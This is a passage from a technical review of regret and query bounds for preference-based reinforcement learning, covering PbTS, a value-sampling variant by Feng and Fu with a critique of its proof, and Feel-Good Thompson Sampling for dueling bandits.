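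The ℓ₁ dimension doesn't always give a better regret bound than the ℓ₂ dimension, although Wu and Sun describe it as strictly better. Their bound is proportional to the ℓ₁ dimension, while the usual ℓ₂ argument gives a bound proportional to the square root of the ℓ₂ dimension. If both dimensions are 100, the ℓ₁ bound is ten times larger.

### From regret to estimation errors

Since each comparator is the previous round's new policy, the proof bounds the losses of the new policies and doubles the result. Let V(π; r, P) be the value of a policy π under rewards r and transitions P. Given the data so far, the true pair (r★, P★) and the sampled pair (rₜ, Pₜ) have the same distribution. The policy π★ is optimal for the first pair and πₜ for the second, so their values have the same average:

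E[V(π★; r★, P★)] = E[V(πₜ; rₜ, Pₜ)].

The new policy's expected loss is therefore

E[V(πₜ; rₜ, Pₜ) − V(πₜ; r★, P★)].

This is the amount by which the sampled model overestimates the value of its own best policy, πₜ. It no longer involves the unknown optimal policy. Because the learner runs πₜ, it collects data about the policy whose value the model may have overestimated.

The proof then replaces the sampled transitions with the true ones, which gives the transition part of the loss,

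E[V(πₜ; rₜ, Pₜ) − V(πₜ; rₜ, P★)].

The remaining part is the error in the rewards under the true transitions, E[V(πₜ; rₜ, P★) − V(πₜ; r★, P★)]. Comparisons do not directly limit this error, because they only provide evidence about differences. But the comparator was chosen before the draw, so its value has the same average under the sampled rewards as under the true ones:

E[V(π′ₜ; rₜ, P★)] = E[V(π′ₜ; r★, P★)].

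Subtracting these equal quantities turns the reward part into

E[(V(πₜ; rₜ, P★) − V(π′ₜ; rₜ, P★)) − (V(πₜ; r★, P★) − V(π′ₜ; r★, P★))].

This is the error in the new policy's lead over the comparator, which is what a comparison of their trajectories measures.

In the two-hypothesis example after one preference for x, the new policy's total reward is always 1 under the sampled rewards. Under the true rewards, it is 1 with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, so the sampled rewards overestimate the total by 0.39 on average. If the comparator is X, its average value is 0.73 under both the sampled and the true rewards, so subtracting it leaves the overestimate at 0.39.

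The proof also requires the rewards and transitions to be independent given the data, because it combines sampled rewards with the true transitions. This holds if their priors are independent. A robot's unknown load could violate the assumption if it affects both how the robot moves and how much people mind when it falls.

The proof also doesn't quite match the algorithm. PbTS updates the transition posterior using only the new policy's trajectories, whereas the proof assumes a posterior based on both trajectories. Using both would fix this and double the learner's data about transitions.

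### Would a second draw work as the comparator?

The subtraction works if the sampled and true rewards have the same distribution given the past data and the comparator. The previous round's policy satisfies this condition because the data and earlier random draws determine it before the learner draws rₜ. As in PR-LSVI, the new policy would not satisfy it.

A second independent draw also satisfies the condition, because it depends on the data but contains no other information about rₜ or r★. The two policies also have the same expected loss, so the regret of one is again half the total. The rest of the proof does not depend on how the learner chose the comparator. PbTS with a second draw should therefore have the same bound, though it requires extra planning.

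The two choices are also similar in practice. If the posterior hardly changes between rounds, the previous policy is almost an independent draw from the current posterior. The main difference is that PbTS runs every policy in two consecutive rounds, so neighbouring comparisons share a policy.

### Bounding the errors

To bound the errors in rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun define a version space around the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the rewards, it contains every function whose predicted preference probabilities are close to those of the estimate on past queries. The squared differences in probability must sum to at most

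β = 98 log(2N/δ),

where N is a bracketing number and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The true function is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the data determine the set, and the sampled function has the same distribution as the true one, the sampled function is also in it with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1/T, the exceptions add only a constant to the sum of errors over all T rounds.

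With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 rounds and δ = 1/T, β is about 1,900. PbTS never computes the set, so this large constant loosens the bound but doesn't affect what the learner does.

Next, the proof converts probabilities into rewards. Squared reward errors can be κ² times as large as squared probability errors. The regret bound contains the square root of the squared reward errors, so it is proportional to κ.

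The eluder dimension then limits how often the functions in the version space can disagree by more than some amount ω. Write D for the ℓ₁ eluder dimension at precision ω. If there are n rounds with such large disagreements, a counting argument finds one whose input depends on at least n/D − 1 separate groups of earlier inputs. The two functions that disagree in this round must also have disagreed by more than ω in total on each group. But their absolute differences over all past inputs sum to at most 2√(Tβ), where β now includes the factor of κ² for rewards. So there can be at most 2√(Tβ)/ω groups, and

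n ≤ D(2√(Tβ)/ω + 1).

Large disagreements are therefore rarer than small ones. The disagreements sum to order D√(Tβ), up to a logarithm. This sum gives the third term of the regret bound, and a similar argument for the transitions gives the second. Setting ω = ε/2 also gives the first of the two query bounds.

The constants in the proof are large. In the two-hypothesis example with 1,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.1, they give a bound of about 410,000 queries. The learner can make at most 1,000 queries and makes about eight on average.

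### The cost of skipped questions

The term Tε seems too small. In a round without a question, the average disagreement between two independent draws is at most ε, and Wu and Sun conclude that the expected error is also at most ε. But the sampled reward function is not independent of the new trajectory, which the learner chose because it has a high reward under that function.

Suppose there are 100 actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. PbTS samples a hypothesis and takes the best action under it. For two different actions, both have reward 0 under almost all hypotheses, so the expected disagreement is only 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396. With a threshold of 0.04, the learner therefore never asks for a preference. It keeps choosing actions at random and loses an average of 0.99 per policy per round, about 25 times the 0.04 that the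 proof allows.

With K actions and a threshold of 4/K, the loss stays near 1 as K grows and the threshold shrinks towards zero, so no constant factor would fix the bound. If there are finitely many policies, multiplying Tε by their number is enough, because the error on the chosen policy is at most the sum of the errors on all of them. Linear classes probably need a much smaller factor. The corresponding term for PR-LSVI is εT√d, where √d accounts for the dependence between the sampled rewards and the chosen policy.

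For a fixed class, the correction does not change how regret and queries trade off as T grows, but it does matter for choosing a threshold. A threshold that looks small compared with the possible rewards may still be too large if there are many alternatives, each unlikely to be the best. This problem does not arise in rounds where the learner asks, because the proof uses the largest disagreement in the version space for those rounds.

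### Linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the difference between two trajectories' totals is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. The class of reward differences is therefore linear too. For linear preference models, Chen and colleagues bound the ℓ₂ eluder dimension at precision α by order d log(LS/α), where L and S here limit the sizes of the features and weights. The ℓ₁ dimension is no larger, and log N_R is of order d. The reward part of the regret bound is then of order

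κ d^(3/2) √T,

and the second query bound is of order κ²d²/ε², up to logarithms.

With d = 10 and κ = 5.1, the reward part is about 160√T. Pacchiano and colleagues' optimistic algorithm has a bound of order κd√T, or about 51√T, when the transitions are known, and it holds for every problem in the class. The extra factor of √d in the reward part comes from the ℓ₁ argument, not from Thompson sampling itself.

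### A more general measure of complexity

Wu and Sun also prove a version of the theorem without this factor. It replaces the eluder dimension with the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient (SEC), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2022. To define the SEC for rewards, Wu and Sun take a sequence of policy pairs and, for each pair, a candidate reward function. They divide the candidate's squared error on the new pair by its total squared error on all earlier pairs, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. This ratio is large only if a candidate that fits the earlier pairs well is badly wrong on the new one. They then add up the ratios over T rounds, take the largest possible sum, and average it over true models drawn from the prior.

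If C_P and C_R are the coefficients for transitions and rewards, the regret bound becomes

Tε + H√(C_P TH log N_P) + κ√(C_R T log N_R),

up to logarithms, and the query bound becomes κ²C_R log N_R / ε². For linear rewards, C_R is of order d, so the reward part improves to κd√T. This matches the growth of Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for known transitions. The first term is the same as before, so it presumably needs the same correction.

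According to Xie and colleagues, three common complexity measures bound the original version of the SEC from above: the eluder dimension, the Bellman eluder dimension and the bilinear rank. The SEC can therefore be small for some classes with a large eluder dimension.

PbTS also works without changes if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The regret bound stays the same because it already measures rewards on whole trajectories. But planning is again the obstacle, and Wu and Sun know of no efficient way to plan with such rewards, even with few states and actions. In special cases, the learner can add the relevant part of the history to the state. If a robot has to close every door that it opens and there are three doors, three extra bits can record which ones are still open.

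### What happens if the prior is wrong

The theorem assumes that the true rewards and transitions are drawn from the learner's priors, and even then it bounds only the average regret. In the two-hypothesis example with a threshold of 0.1, the learner stops asking when one hypothesis has a probability of 0.98. That hypothesis is false 1.8% of the time, and the learner then runs the worse policy in 98% of all later rounds. The Bayesian regret averages these permanent failures with the small losses in the other 98.2% of cases.

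Russo and Van Roy's bound for wrong priors, with its factor c, also applies to PbTS. It covers both the regret and the number of queries, because neither can be negative. With separate priors over rewards and transitions, the two factors multiply, so two factors of 10 give a combined factor of 100. For a uniform prior over 1,000 models, the bound gives a very weak worst-case guarantee that the regret on any one model is at most 1,000 times the Bayesian regret.

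The query rule can make a wrong prior much more harmful. Suppose x is better, but the learner initially gives this a probability of 0.001. If it compared x and y in every round, the answers would usually correct the prior within a few dozen comparisons, since seven more preferences for x than for y are enough to make the hypotheses about equally likely. But the initial expected disagreement is only 0.004, so with a threshold of 0.1, PbTS never requests a comparison and chooses the worse policy 99.9% of the time forever. It also never requests a comparison for any other initial probability below about 2.6%.

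A threshold of 0.001 would let the learner ask whenever it ran both policies, although at first its policy would change only about once in 500 rounds. Requiring a few comparisons at the start would be a more direct safeguard, but PbTS does not include this. If the prior gives the true model no weight, no amount of feedback will lead the learner to it.

### Approximate posteriors

Wu and Sun identify posterior sampling as the main computational bottleneck. Exact sampling is usually infeasible for neural networks, but they note that earlier researchers approximated it by bootstrapping and got competitive results on common reinforcement learning benchmarks. In bootstrapping, the learner trains several models on different random resamples of the data and picks one at random. Planning may be just as hard as posterior sampling, because the theorem assumes an exact planning oracle and ordinary value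 iteration is infeasible in large state spaces.

This is a reasonable case for trying PbTS with approximate posteriors, but it does not extend the theorem to them. The proof uses the exact posterior to exchange the true model for the sampled one, to subtract the comparator's value, and to show that the sampled functions lie in the version space. If the learner's sampling probabilities are off by at most η in total variation distance, the first two steps can each add an error of up to Hη per round. With H = 10 and η = 0.01, the two errors together are up to 0.2 per round for each policy. Their sum over all rounds grows in proportion to T unless the approximation improves as data accumulate.

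A small ensemble cannot achieve this in general. Ten equally likely models can represent a probability of 0.98 only as 0.9 or 1. At 0.9 the learner explores too much, and at 1 it does not explore at all. Wu and Sun do not test PbTS in experiments, so the effect of such errors on preference learning remains open.

### The dependence on κ

Even with exact posteriors, the reward term can be too large to be useful. With the logistic link and total rewards between 0 and 10, κ is about 22,000. If D_R and log N_R were both 1, this term alone would exceed the maximum possible regret for the first 1.2 million rounds.

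Part of the problem may be that the theorem treats every comparison as if it were the least informative one. But the posterior changes much more after an informative answer than after an uninformative one, so PbTS may do much better than its bound when most comparisons are between trajectories with similar rewards.

Recent work on single actions supports this possibility. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) points out that a localised eluder dimension avoids the dependence on κ only once the learner has narrowed down the candidates, and that the regret before then adds a separate term. The paper introduces a locally sensitive dimension designed for preferences and an optimistic algorithm, and concludes that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. Nobody seems to have proved a similar result for PbTS, where the learner chooses policies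 and cannot fully control which trajectories the person compares.

PbTS also has to learn a complete transition model, even if many details of the next state don't affect future rewards. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* avoids this by sampling functions that directly estimate the value of each action, and also obtains a regret bound of order √T.

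## A variant that samples value functions instead of models

PbTS draws a reward function and a transition model, and must then compute the best policy for them. The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) instead draws an action-value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. The learner can follow a drawn function without planning, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest value.

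Researchers call such methods model-free because they usually don't use a model of the transitions. But Feng and Fu's analysis assumes the transitions are known, and the proof of their regret bound has a serious gap.

### Rewards implied by a value function

People compare whole trajectories, so the learner has to work out what total rewards a value function predicts. By the Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. A candidate value function f therefore implies the reward

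r_f(s, a) = fₕ(s, a) − the average over next states s′ of max fₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose a candidate assigns a value of 0.9 to opening the door and, once the door is open, 0.6 to walking through and 0.3 to turning away. The implied reward for opening the door is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The episode ends after the second step, so the implied rewards there equal the values, 0.6 and 0.3. The total implied reward is 0.9 for opening the door and walking through, and 0.6 for opening it and turning away. Under the logistic link, this candidate predicts that a person prefers the first trajectory with probability Φ(0.3) = 0.57.

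Each round then works much as in PbTS, except that the new policy is the greedy policy of the drawn value function, which takes the highest-valued action in every state. The comparator is again the previous round's policy. The variant has no rule for skipping questions, so T rounds need T preferences.

The learner needs the transition probabilities to average over next states. Using the observed next state instead would not work in a random environment. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0. Its true value is 0.5. With the observed next state, the action's implied reward is −0.5 if it leads to the good state and 0.5 if it leads to the bad one, so both trajectories appear to have a total of 0.5. The true value function would then predict that a person is equally likely to prefer either trajectory, although a person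 prefers the one with the good state 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, the learner would reject the true value function.

If transitions are deterministic, there is only one possible next state and the problem disappears. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind PbOP, use this fact in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their optimistic algorithm observes each trajectory's total reward and needs neither a transition model nor a separate reward model.

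### The Bellman eluder dimension

The regret bound uses a complexity measure from Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, who studied learners that see a numerical reward at every step. The measure is based on the Bellman error of a candidate f,

fₕ(s, a) − [r★(s, a) + the average over s′ of max fₕ₊₁(s′, a′)],

where r★ is the true reward. The error is zero everywhere for the true value function. If the transitions are known, the error is also exactly r_f(s, a) − r★(s, a), the amount by which the implied reward is wrong.

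The Bellman eluder dimension replaces the sequence of inputs in the ordinary eluder dimension with a sequence of distributions over state-action pairs, such as those that different policies produce at step h. A distribution is ε-independent of the earlier ones if, for some candidate, the squares of its average Bellman errors under the earlier distributions sum to at most ε², but its average Bellman error under the new one is more than ε. The dimension is again the length of the longest sequence, at any step, in which each distribution is ε-independent of the earlier ones.

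Averages can be much easier to estimate than errors at single state-action pairs, so the measure can be small even when the ordinary eluder dimension is large. Jin and colleagues construct problems where the measure is at most 5 while the ordinary eluder dimension and another common measure, the Bellman rank, are arbitrarily large.

They make two assumptions about the class of candidates:

- **Realizability:** the class contains the true value function.
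- **Completeness:** for any candidate fₕ₊₁ for the next step, the class for step h contains the function r★(s, a) + the average of max fₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

Completeness is more demanding than realizability. Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the class must also contain each new function's Bellman update. Jin and colleagues relax completeness by letting a separate, larger class contain the updates.

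Their algorithm, GOLF, fits each candidate to the observed reward plus the candidate's own value for the next state. It keeps the candidates that fit nearly as well as possible and follows the most optimistic one. Its regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(dTβ), up to smaller factors, where d is the Bellman eluder dimension and β is the logarithm of a covering number.

### The theorem and its proof

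Feng and Fu's Theorem 4.1 has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

H√(dTβ), with β = 98κ² log(2HN/δ),

where N is a bracketing number and both d and N refer to an enlarged class of value functions. For linear value functions with d features, the bound is of order κHd√T, up to logarithms.

The proof starts like the one for PbTS. It replaces the true value function with the sampled one. The new policy's expected loss then becomes the amount by which the sampled function overestimates that policy's value. This overestimate is the sum, over the H steps, of the sampled function's average Bellman error under the new policy.

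Feng and Fu then use a likelihood bound from Wu and Sun to argue that, at each step, the squared Bellman errors on past data sum to at most order β. They apply a lemma from Jin and colleagues to turn this into a bound of order √(dTβ) on the errors under the new policies, then sum over the H steps to get the theorem.

### Completing the class

The class has to be larger because Feng and Fu's Bellman operator, the rule that computes the updates, averages over the posterior. The updates therefore depend on the data, and the completed class must contain the result for every posterior the learner might reach. A linear class stays linear after this step, but a finite class can grow a great deal, since T answers have 2^T possible outcomes. Feng and Fu acknowledge that the logarithm of the covering number could then be as large as T log 2, which would make the regret bound proportional to T. The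 formula would then give a bound of about 8κHT√d, which is more than the learner could lose.

This concession may be too pessimistic for a fixed finite class. Each posterior is a list of K weights for the K original candidates, however many posteriors there are. The completed class should therefore need at most about HK parameters, and the logarithm of its covering number should be of order HK log T, up to further logarithms. This is still a large increase, since with 1,000 candidates and ten steps, HK is 10,000, while the logarithm of the original number of candidates is about 7. But the bound would eventually grow as √T. Feng and Fu leave open which other classes remain manageable after completion.

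### Comparisons do not limit the error at each step

The gap is in the bound on squared Bellman errors. Wu and Sun's likelihood result applies when the probability of each answer is Φ(g(x)), where x is the input and g is the unknown function. In their proof, x is a pair of trajectories and g is the difference in total reward. Feng and Fu apply the result with a single state-action pair as x and its value as g, which treats the person as having judged one action when they judged two whole trajectories.

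The door example shows that the resulting bound is false. The candidate above implies rewards of 0.3 for opening the door, 0.6 for walking through and 0.3 for turning away. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that for every other trajectory the candidate also moves 0.2 of the reward from the first step to the second. The candidate gives every trajectory its correct total, so no comparison could provide evidence against it. But its Bellman error is always −0.2 at the first step and +0.2 at the second. After a million rounds, the squared errors at each step sum to about 40,000, and this sum grows in proportion to T, whereas β grows only logarithmically.

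GOLF does not have this problem because it observes the reward at each step and would soon learn that opening the door earns 0.5 instead of 0.3.

Another step of the proof bounds the error in the best value of the next state by the error on past data. But the earlier policies may never have taken the best action under the true value function, in which case the data provide little information about that action's value.

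In the door example, the errors of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel, and the candidate has the same best policy as the true value function, so the example does not disprove the regret bound itself.

### An exponential gap

In other problems, being unable to separate the steps makes learning much harder. Chen, Jia and their co-authors prove this with an example in which the transitions are known and each episode has two steps. The learner's first action is to choose from a large set of directions in d dimensions, one of which, v, is the best. The first reward increases with the alignment between the chosen direction and v, and the second decreases by the same amount. Choosing v itself also earns a bonus of 1/9. The total is therefore 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for v.

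If the learner sees both rewards, every episode shows how close its choice was to v, and it can find a nearly optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes, where ε is the loss it can accept. If it sees only their total, every wrong direction looks the same, and it can do little better than trying directions one by one. With d = 200 and ε = 0.1, it needs about 4 million episodes with per-step rewards (ignoring constants and logarithms), but with only totals it has up to 4 × 10¹⁷ directions to search. Comparisons are no better than totals here, because when two wrong directions are compared, each is equally likely to win, wherever v is.

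This result does not formally contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem allows any candidate for the first step to be combined with any candidate for the second, and the Bellman eluder dimension of such a class is exponential in this example. But the result does rule out a general repair that recovers per-step errors from comparisons, since a learner that could recover them would find v quickly.

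### A bound from the equivalence with PbTS

A better fix is to consider all the steps of a trajectory together. Along any trajectory, the Bellman errors add up to the error in total reward, plus differences between expected and actual next-state values that average to zero. Comparisons provide evidence about total rewards, up to a constant.

With known transitions, in fact, each value function implies exactly one reward function, and its greedy policy is optimal for those rewards. Sampling a value function is then the same as sampling a reward function and planning with it. Feng and Fu's algorithm is therefore PbTS with known transitions and a question in every round. Wu and Sun's argument gives it a Bayesian regret of order

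κ D_R √(T log N_R),

where D_R and N_R now measure the class of implied reward differences between trajectories. This bound needs neither completeness nor an enlarged class. In the example with directions, D_R is exponential, as it should be.

The equivalence also limits what sampling value functions can achieve. Sampling them saves the learner a planning step, but the learner avoids learning the transitions only because Feng and Fu assume it already knows them. In deterministic environments, Wu and Sun's argument should work even with unknown transitions, as long as values and transitions are independent under the prior. That assumption is slightly odd because the value of an action normally depends on where it leads.

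Even then, the bound would cover only average regret over the prior. Theorem 4.1 is stated as a high-probability bound, but its proof swaps the true and sampled value functions, which is valid only on average. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, identical except that one gives every trajectory a total 0.5 higher. Comparisons can't tell them apart, so they stay equally likely. If the higher one is true, the sampled function underestimates the best value by 0.25 on average in every round, and over T rounds the swap is off by about 0.25T. If the lower one is true, the error has the opposite sign, so the two errors cancel only when we average over both cases. Markov's inequality can convert an average bound into a high-probability one, but it multiplies the bound by 1/δ, whereas the bound in Theorem 4.1 grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

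The bound also relies on Feng and Fu's mistaken value of κ for the logistic link. Correcting it would multiply their bound by about 2.5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, and by about 11,000 if they can differ by 10.

Feng and Fu's claim to the first eluder-type regret bound for reinforcement learning from human feedback seems too broad, because the bounds for PbOP and PbTS already contained eluder dimensions. Feng and Fu also borrow their likelihood lemma from the PbTS paper. A narrower claim, about the Bellman eluder dimension, would be more plausible.

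### A small simulation

Feng and Fu tested the method on a randomly generated problem with 15 state-action pairs. They used variational inference to approximate the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, in this case a normal distribution for each value. The fitting procedure rewards a good fit to the answers and penalises distance from the prior. The learner collected five comparisons for each sampled value function instead of one.

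The loss per round fell to nearly zero. The fitted values differed from the true ones but led to a similar policy, as expected when comparisons don't fully determine the values. Feng and Fu also report that the value of the learned function converged to about 65, the true optimal value. Comparisons cannot determine this number, so either the prior supplied it or Feng and Fu evaluated the learned policy using the true rewards. The simulation shows that the method can work on one small problem, but it included no other algorithm as a baseline, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works.

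### Learning values without known transitions

Chen, Jia and their co-authors also give an algorithm for learning from preferences when the transitions are unknown. It chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and imply a large improvement over a fixed reference policy.

An example shows why the rewards and the value function should be chosen together. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action *a* and 0.19 for action *b*. A wrong reward model gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for *a* and 0.39 for *b*. Both models give a total of 0.39 to any trajectory that ends with *b*. A learner that fits the rewards first and then chooses optimistic values for them can therefore settle on the wrong model, take *b* forever and never collect the data that would correct it. Feng and Fu's sampling avoids this problem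 because each draw determines both the rewards and the policy. While the two models are equally likely, the learner takes action *a* half the time, and comparisons of *a* with *b* slowly show which model is right.

In each round of the preference algorithm, the learner follows its new policy for h steps and the reference policy for the rest, once for every h from 1 to H. It compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy. The data therefore show how the total changes as the new policy controls one more step. To find a policy within ε of the best, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

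C H³ log N / ε²,

up to logarithms and a constant that can grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards. N is a covering number, and C is the coverability of the environment, which measures how well a single distribution at each step can cover the states and actions that any policy might visit. C is at most SA for a problem with S states and A actions. In the example with directions, it is at least the number of directions, so the result is consistent with the exponential lower bound.

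The guarantee covers the quality of the final policy but not the regret, because the learner keeps running the reference policy as the comparator. The guarantee also assumes completeness. Choosing the reward and value functions requires a nested optimization that Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient.

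## Feel-Good Thompson Sampling: adding optimism to the posterior

The guarantee for PbTS averages over the prior, so it allows very poor results on problems that the prior makes unlikely. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows how badly ordinary Thompson sampling can do on such a problem, then changes the posterior to obtain worst-case bounds. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adapts this method to preferences between two responses to a prompt.

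### A prior that hides the best action

In Zhang's example, the learner observes numerical rewards and has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 under all N candidate models. The risky action gives a reward of 1 under the true model but at most 0.4 under each of the others. The prior assigns each model probability 1/N.

Thompson sampling takes the risky action only when it draws the true model. In every other round it takes the safe action and learns nothing, because all the models predicted the same reward. The posterior stays uniform, so the learner has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^T of never drawing the true model in T rounds. Its expected regret is therefore at least

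0.5T(1 − 1/N)^T.

With a million models and a million rounds, this is about 184,000. Other algorithms guarantee regret of order √(KT log N) for K actions, or about 5,300 here, ignoring constants. An optimistic learner would try the risky action in the first round, because its value is 1 under one plausible model.

Drawing the true model once may not be enough either. If there are 1,000 models and the learner scores each by its squared error, a single reward of 1 raises the true model's probability only from 0.10% to 0.19%.

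For a fixed number of models, the learner eventually finds the better action, but its regret can grow in proportion to the number of models rather than its logarithm. A good Bayesian guarantee can still hold. With 1,000 models, the learner incurs about 500 in regret on average before it first draws the true one, but the prior gives that model a probability of only 0.001, so this adds only 0.5 to the Bayesian regret.

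The problem remains when feedback comes from comparisons. If nearly every model ranks the safe response first, two independently drawn models will usually both select it, and the person will compare it with itself.

### Rewarding optimistic models

Let f(x, a) be the reward that a model predicts for action a in context x, where the context is whatever the learner sees before acting. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling gives the model a posterior weight proportional to

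p₀(f) × exp( Σ [ −η(r − f(x, a))² + λ max f(x, a′) ] ).

The sum runs over past rounds, p₀ is the prior, r is the observed reward and the maximum is over the available actions a′. The squared error measures how well the model fits the data. The λ term is new and gives more weight to models that predict a high reward for some action, even one the learner has never taken. Zhang caps this predicted reward at a constant to limit how much weight a model can gain in a single round.

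In the example, the highest predicted reward is 1 under the true model and 0.5 under the others, so each round multiplies the true model's relative weight by e^(0.5λ). With a million models and λ = 0.001, the true model has as much weight as all the others together after about 28,000 rounds, even if the learner has never taken the risky action. The regret up to that point is at most 14,000.

The new term also adds weight to models that wrongly predict high rewards. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 0.4, but one model predicts 1. The new term raises the logarithm of that model's weight by 0.0005 per round. With η = 0.25, each trial of the risky action lowers it by 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09. These effects balance when the learner takes the risky action about once in 180 rounds. Each trial adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 560 over a million rounds.

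A larger λ finds good actions sooner but wastes more rounds on bad ones. Zhang's bound reflects this, with one part proportional to λT and another to (log N)/λ. With the best λ, the expected regret is at most

4√((K + 2)T log N).

This is about 30,000 for the example with a million models. For linear rewards with d features, the worst-case regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms. Earlier worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling were of order d^(3/2)√T, which is larger by a factor of √d. PR-LSVI has a similar extra factor because it adds noise in every direction.

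*Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Li and Gu, 2025) distinguishes this cumulative form from one that adds the predicted reward only for the current context. The latter applies optimism directly to the current decision and does not accumulate a bonus over past rounds.

### FGTS.CDB: two responses to one prompt

Li and colleagues call their preference algorithm FGTS.CDB. In each round, the learner sees a prompt x and a set of available responses, and chooses two, a¹ and a². A person then picks one of the two, with probabilities given by the logistic link. There are no state transitions, so the choice of responses does not affect the next prompt.

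The reward of a response is θ·φ(x, a), where the features φ(x, a) have length at most 1 and the unknown weights θ have length at most B. Rewards therefore lie between −B and B. Li and colleagues average the losses of the two responses instead of adding them, so their regret is half what Wu and Sun's definition would give.

In FGTS.CDB, the learner draws two weight vectors, θ¹ and θ², independently from two slightly different posteriors and chooses the best response under each vector. The weights apply to any response with known features. Double Thompson Sampling also draws twice, but it draws a winning probability for each pair of arms, so it needs the same arms in every round.

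To form the posterior for θ¹, the learner multiplies the prior by exp(−L) for every past round, where

L = η log(1 + exp(−y θ·[φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²)])) − μ max θ·[φ(x, a′) − φ(x, a²)].

Here y is 1 if the person preferred a¹ and −1 otherwise. The η term is the usual logistic loss, and η = 1 gives the exact likelihood. The theorem uses η = 0.25, so each answer counts a quarter as much as under Bayes' rule. The μ term favours weights under which some available response would have been much better than the rival, a². The posterior for θ² is the same, except that a¹ is the rival.

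### Why the rival's reward is subtracted

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons, so no answer can count against a model for doing it. With Zhang's original term, a model that inflated every reward by 1 would still gain a factor of e^μ in every round. If the model were also slightly wrong about which response is best, the accumulated bonus could outweigh the evidence against it. Subtracting the rival's reward removes the constant, which is also why P-OMLE subtracts the reward of its reference trajectory.

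The subtraction also makes the proof work. Let r be the sampled reward function, r★ the true one, a the response that is best under r, b the rival and a★ the truly best response. Define two quantities:

lead error = [r(a) − r(b)] − [r★(a) − r★(b)]

optimism = [r(a) − r(b)] − [r★(a★) − r★(b)]

The true loss, r★(a★) − r★(a), is the lead error minus the optimism. Comparisons limit the lead error because it concerns the two responses that the person judged. The new term in the posterior favours draws with high optimism. If optimism were defined without subtracting the rival's reward, the decomposition would also contain the error in that reward, which comparisons cannot limit.

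The optimism depends on the rival, so the rival must be independent of the sampled rewards given the past data, much as in the proofs for PR-LSVI and PbTS. The two independent draws guarantee this.

### The d√T bound and its constant

Li and colleagues prove that with μ = 1/(10e^B√T), the expected regret is at most of order d√T, up to logarithms, for every θ in the allowed range. They also prove a matching lower bound. If the features of the available responses fill the unit ball and the number of rounds is at least of order d²/B², every algorithm has expected regret of at least order d√T for some θ.

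The full upper bound is 10e^B d√T multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Reward differences can be as large as 2B, so e^B is roughly √κ. For rewards between −5 and 5, e^B is about 148, whereas κ is about 22,000. The bounds for PbTS and for Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm are proportional to κ, although they cover trajectories. This bound probably grows with √κ instead because answers on the flat part of the logistic curve have low noise.

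The other constants are still large. With B = 1, five features, 2,500 rounds and a uniform prior, the bound is about 59,000, but the regret cannot exceed 5,000. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about a million rounds.

### The decoupling coefficient

For general reward classes, the main difficulty is that the learner chooses a response because the sampled model rates it highly, and the model's error on that response can be much larger than its typical error. In the earlier example with 100 actions, one of which has reward 1 and the rest 0, the sampled model predicts 1 for the action the learner chooses and is wrong 99% of the time. If we instead draw the model and the action independently, the average squared error is about 0.02.

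Zhang's decoupling coefficient limits how far apart these two kinds of error can be. In Li and colleagues' version for preferences, the error is a model's predicted reward difference for a pair of responses minus the true difference. The coefficient, dc, is the smallest number for which

average error ≤ s × dc + (average squared error with separate draws)/(4s)

for every s > 0 and every joint distribution of a model and a pair. The best choice of s turns the right-hand side into the square root of dc times the separate squared error. With K single actions, dc is at most K. In the 100-action example, the limit on the error is √(100 × 0.0198) = 1.41, and the actual error is 0.99.

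This coefficient describes one context at a time, unlike the eluder dimension, which describes a sequence of inputs. The coefficient is at most d for linear rewards and at most K(K − 1)/2 for pairs chosen from K responses.

The general theorem also depends on how much prior probability lies near the truth. Let L₀ limit how fast rewards change with the model's parameters, and let M be minus the logarithm of the prior probability of parameters within 2/(L₀T) of the true ones. The expected regret is then of order

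√(M × T × dc),

with a constant that again depends on B. (Li and colleagues print dc outside the square root, but their choice of μ and their special cases only make sense with it inside.)

| Reward class | Order of M | Bound on dc | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d | d | d√T |
| General with d parameters, K responses | d | K² | K√(dT) |
| Linear, N candidate models | log N | d | √(dT log N) |

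With d = 10, these regrets are about 10√T for the linear class, 101√T for a general class with 32 responses, and 8√T for 1,000 linear models. The bound for K responses is weak unless K is small, but it allows nonlinear rewards as long as the class contains the true reward function.

### Optimistic alternatives

Before FGTS.CDB, algorithms for contextual dueling bandits mostly relied on optimism. Saha proposed MaxInP and Sta'D in 2021, and Bengs and colleagues proposed CoLSTIM in 2022.

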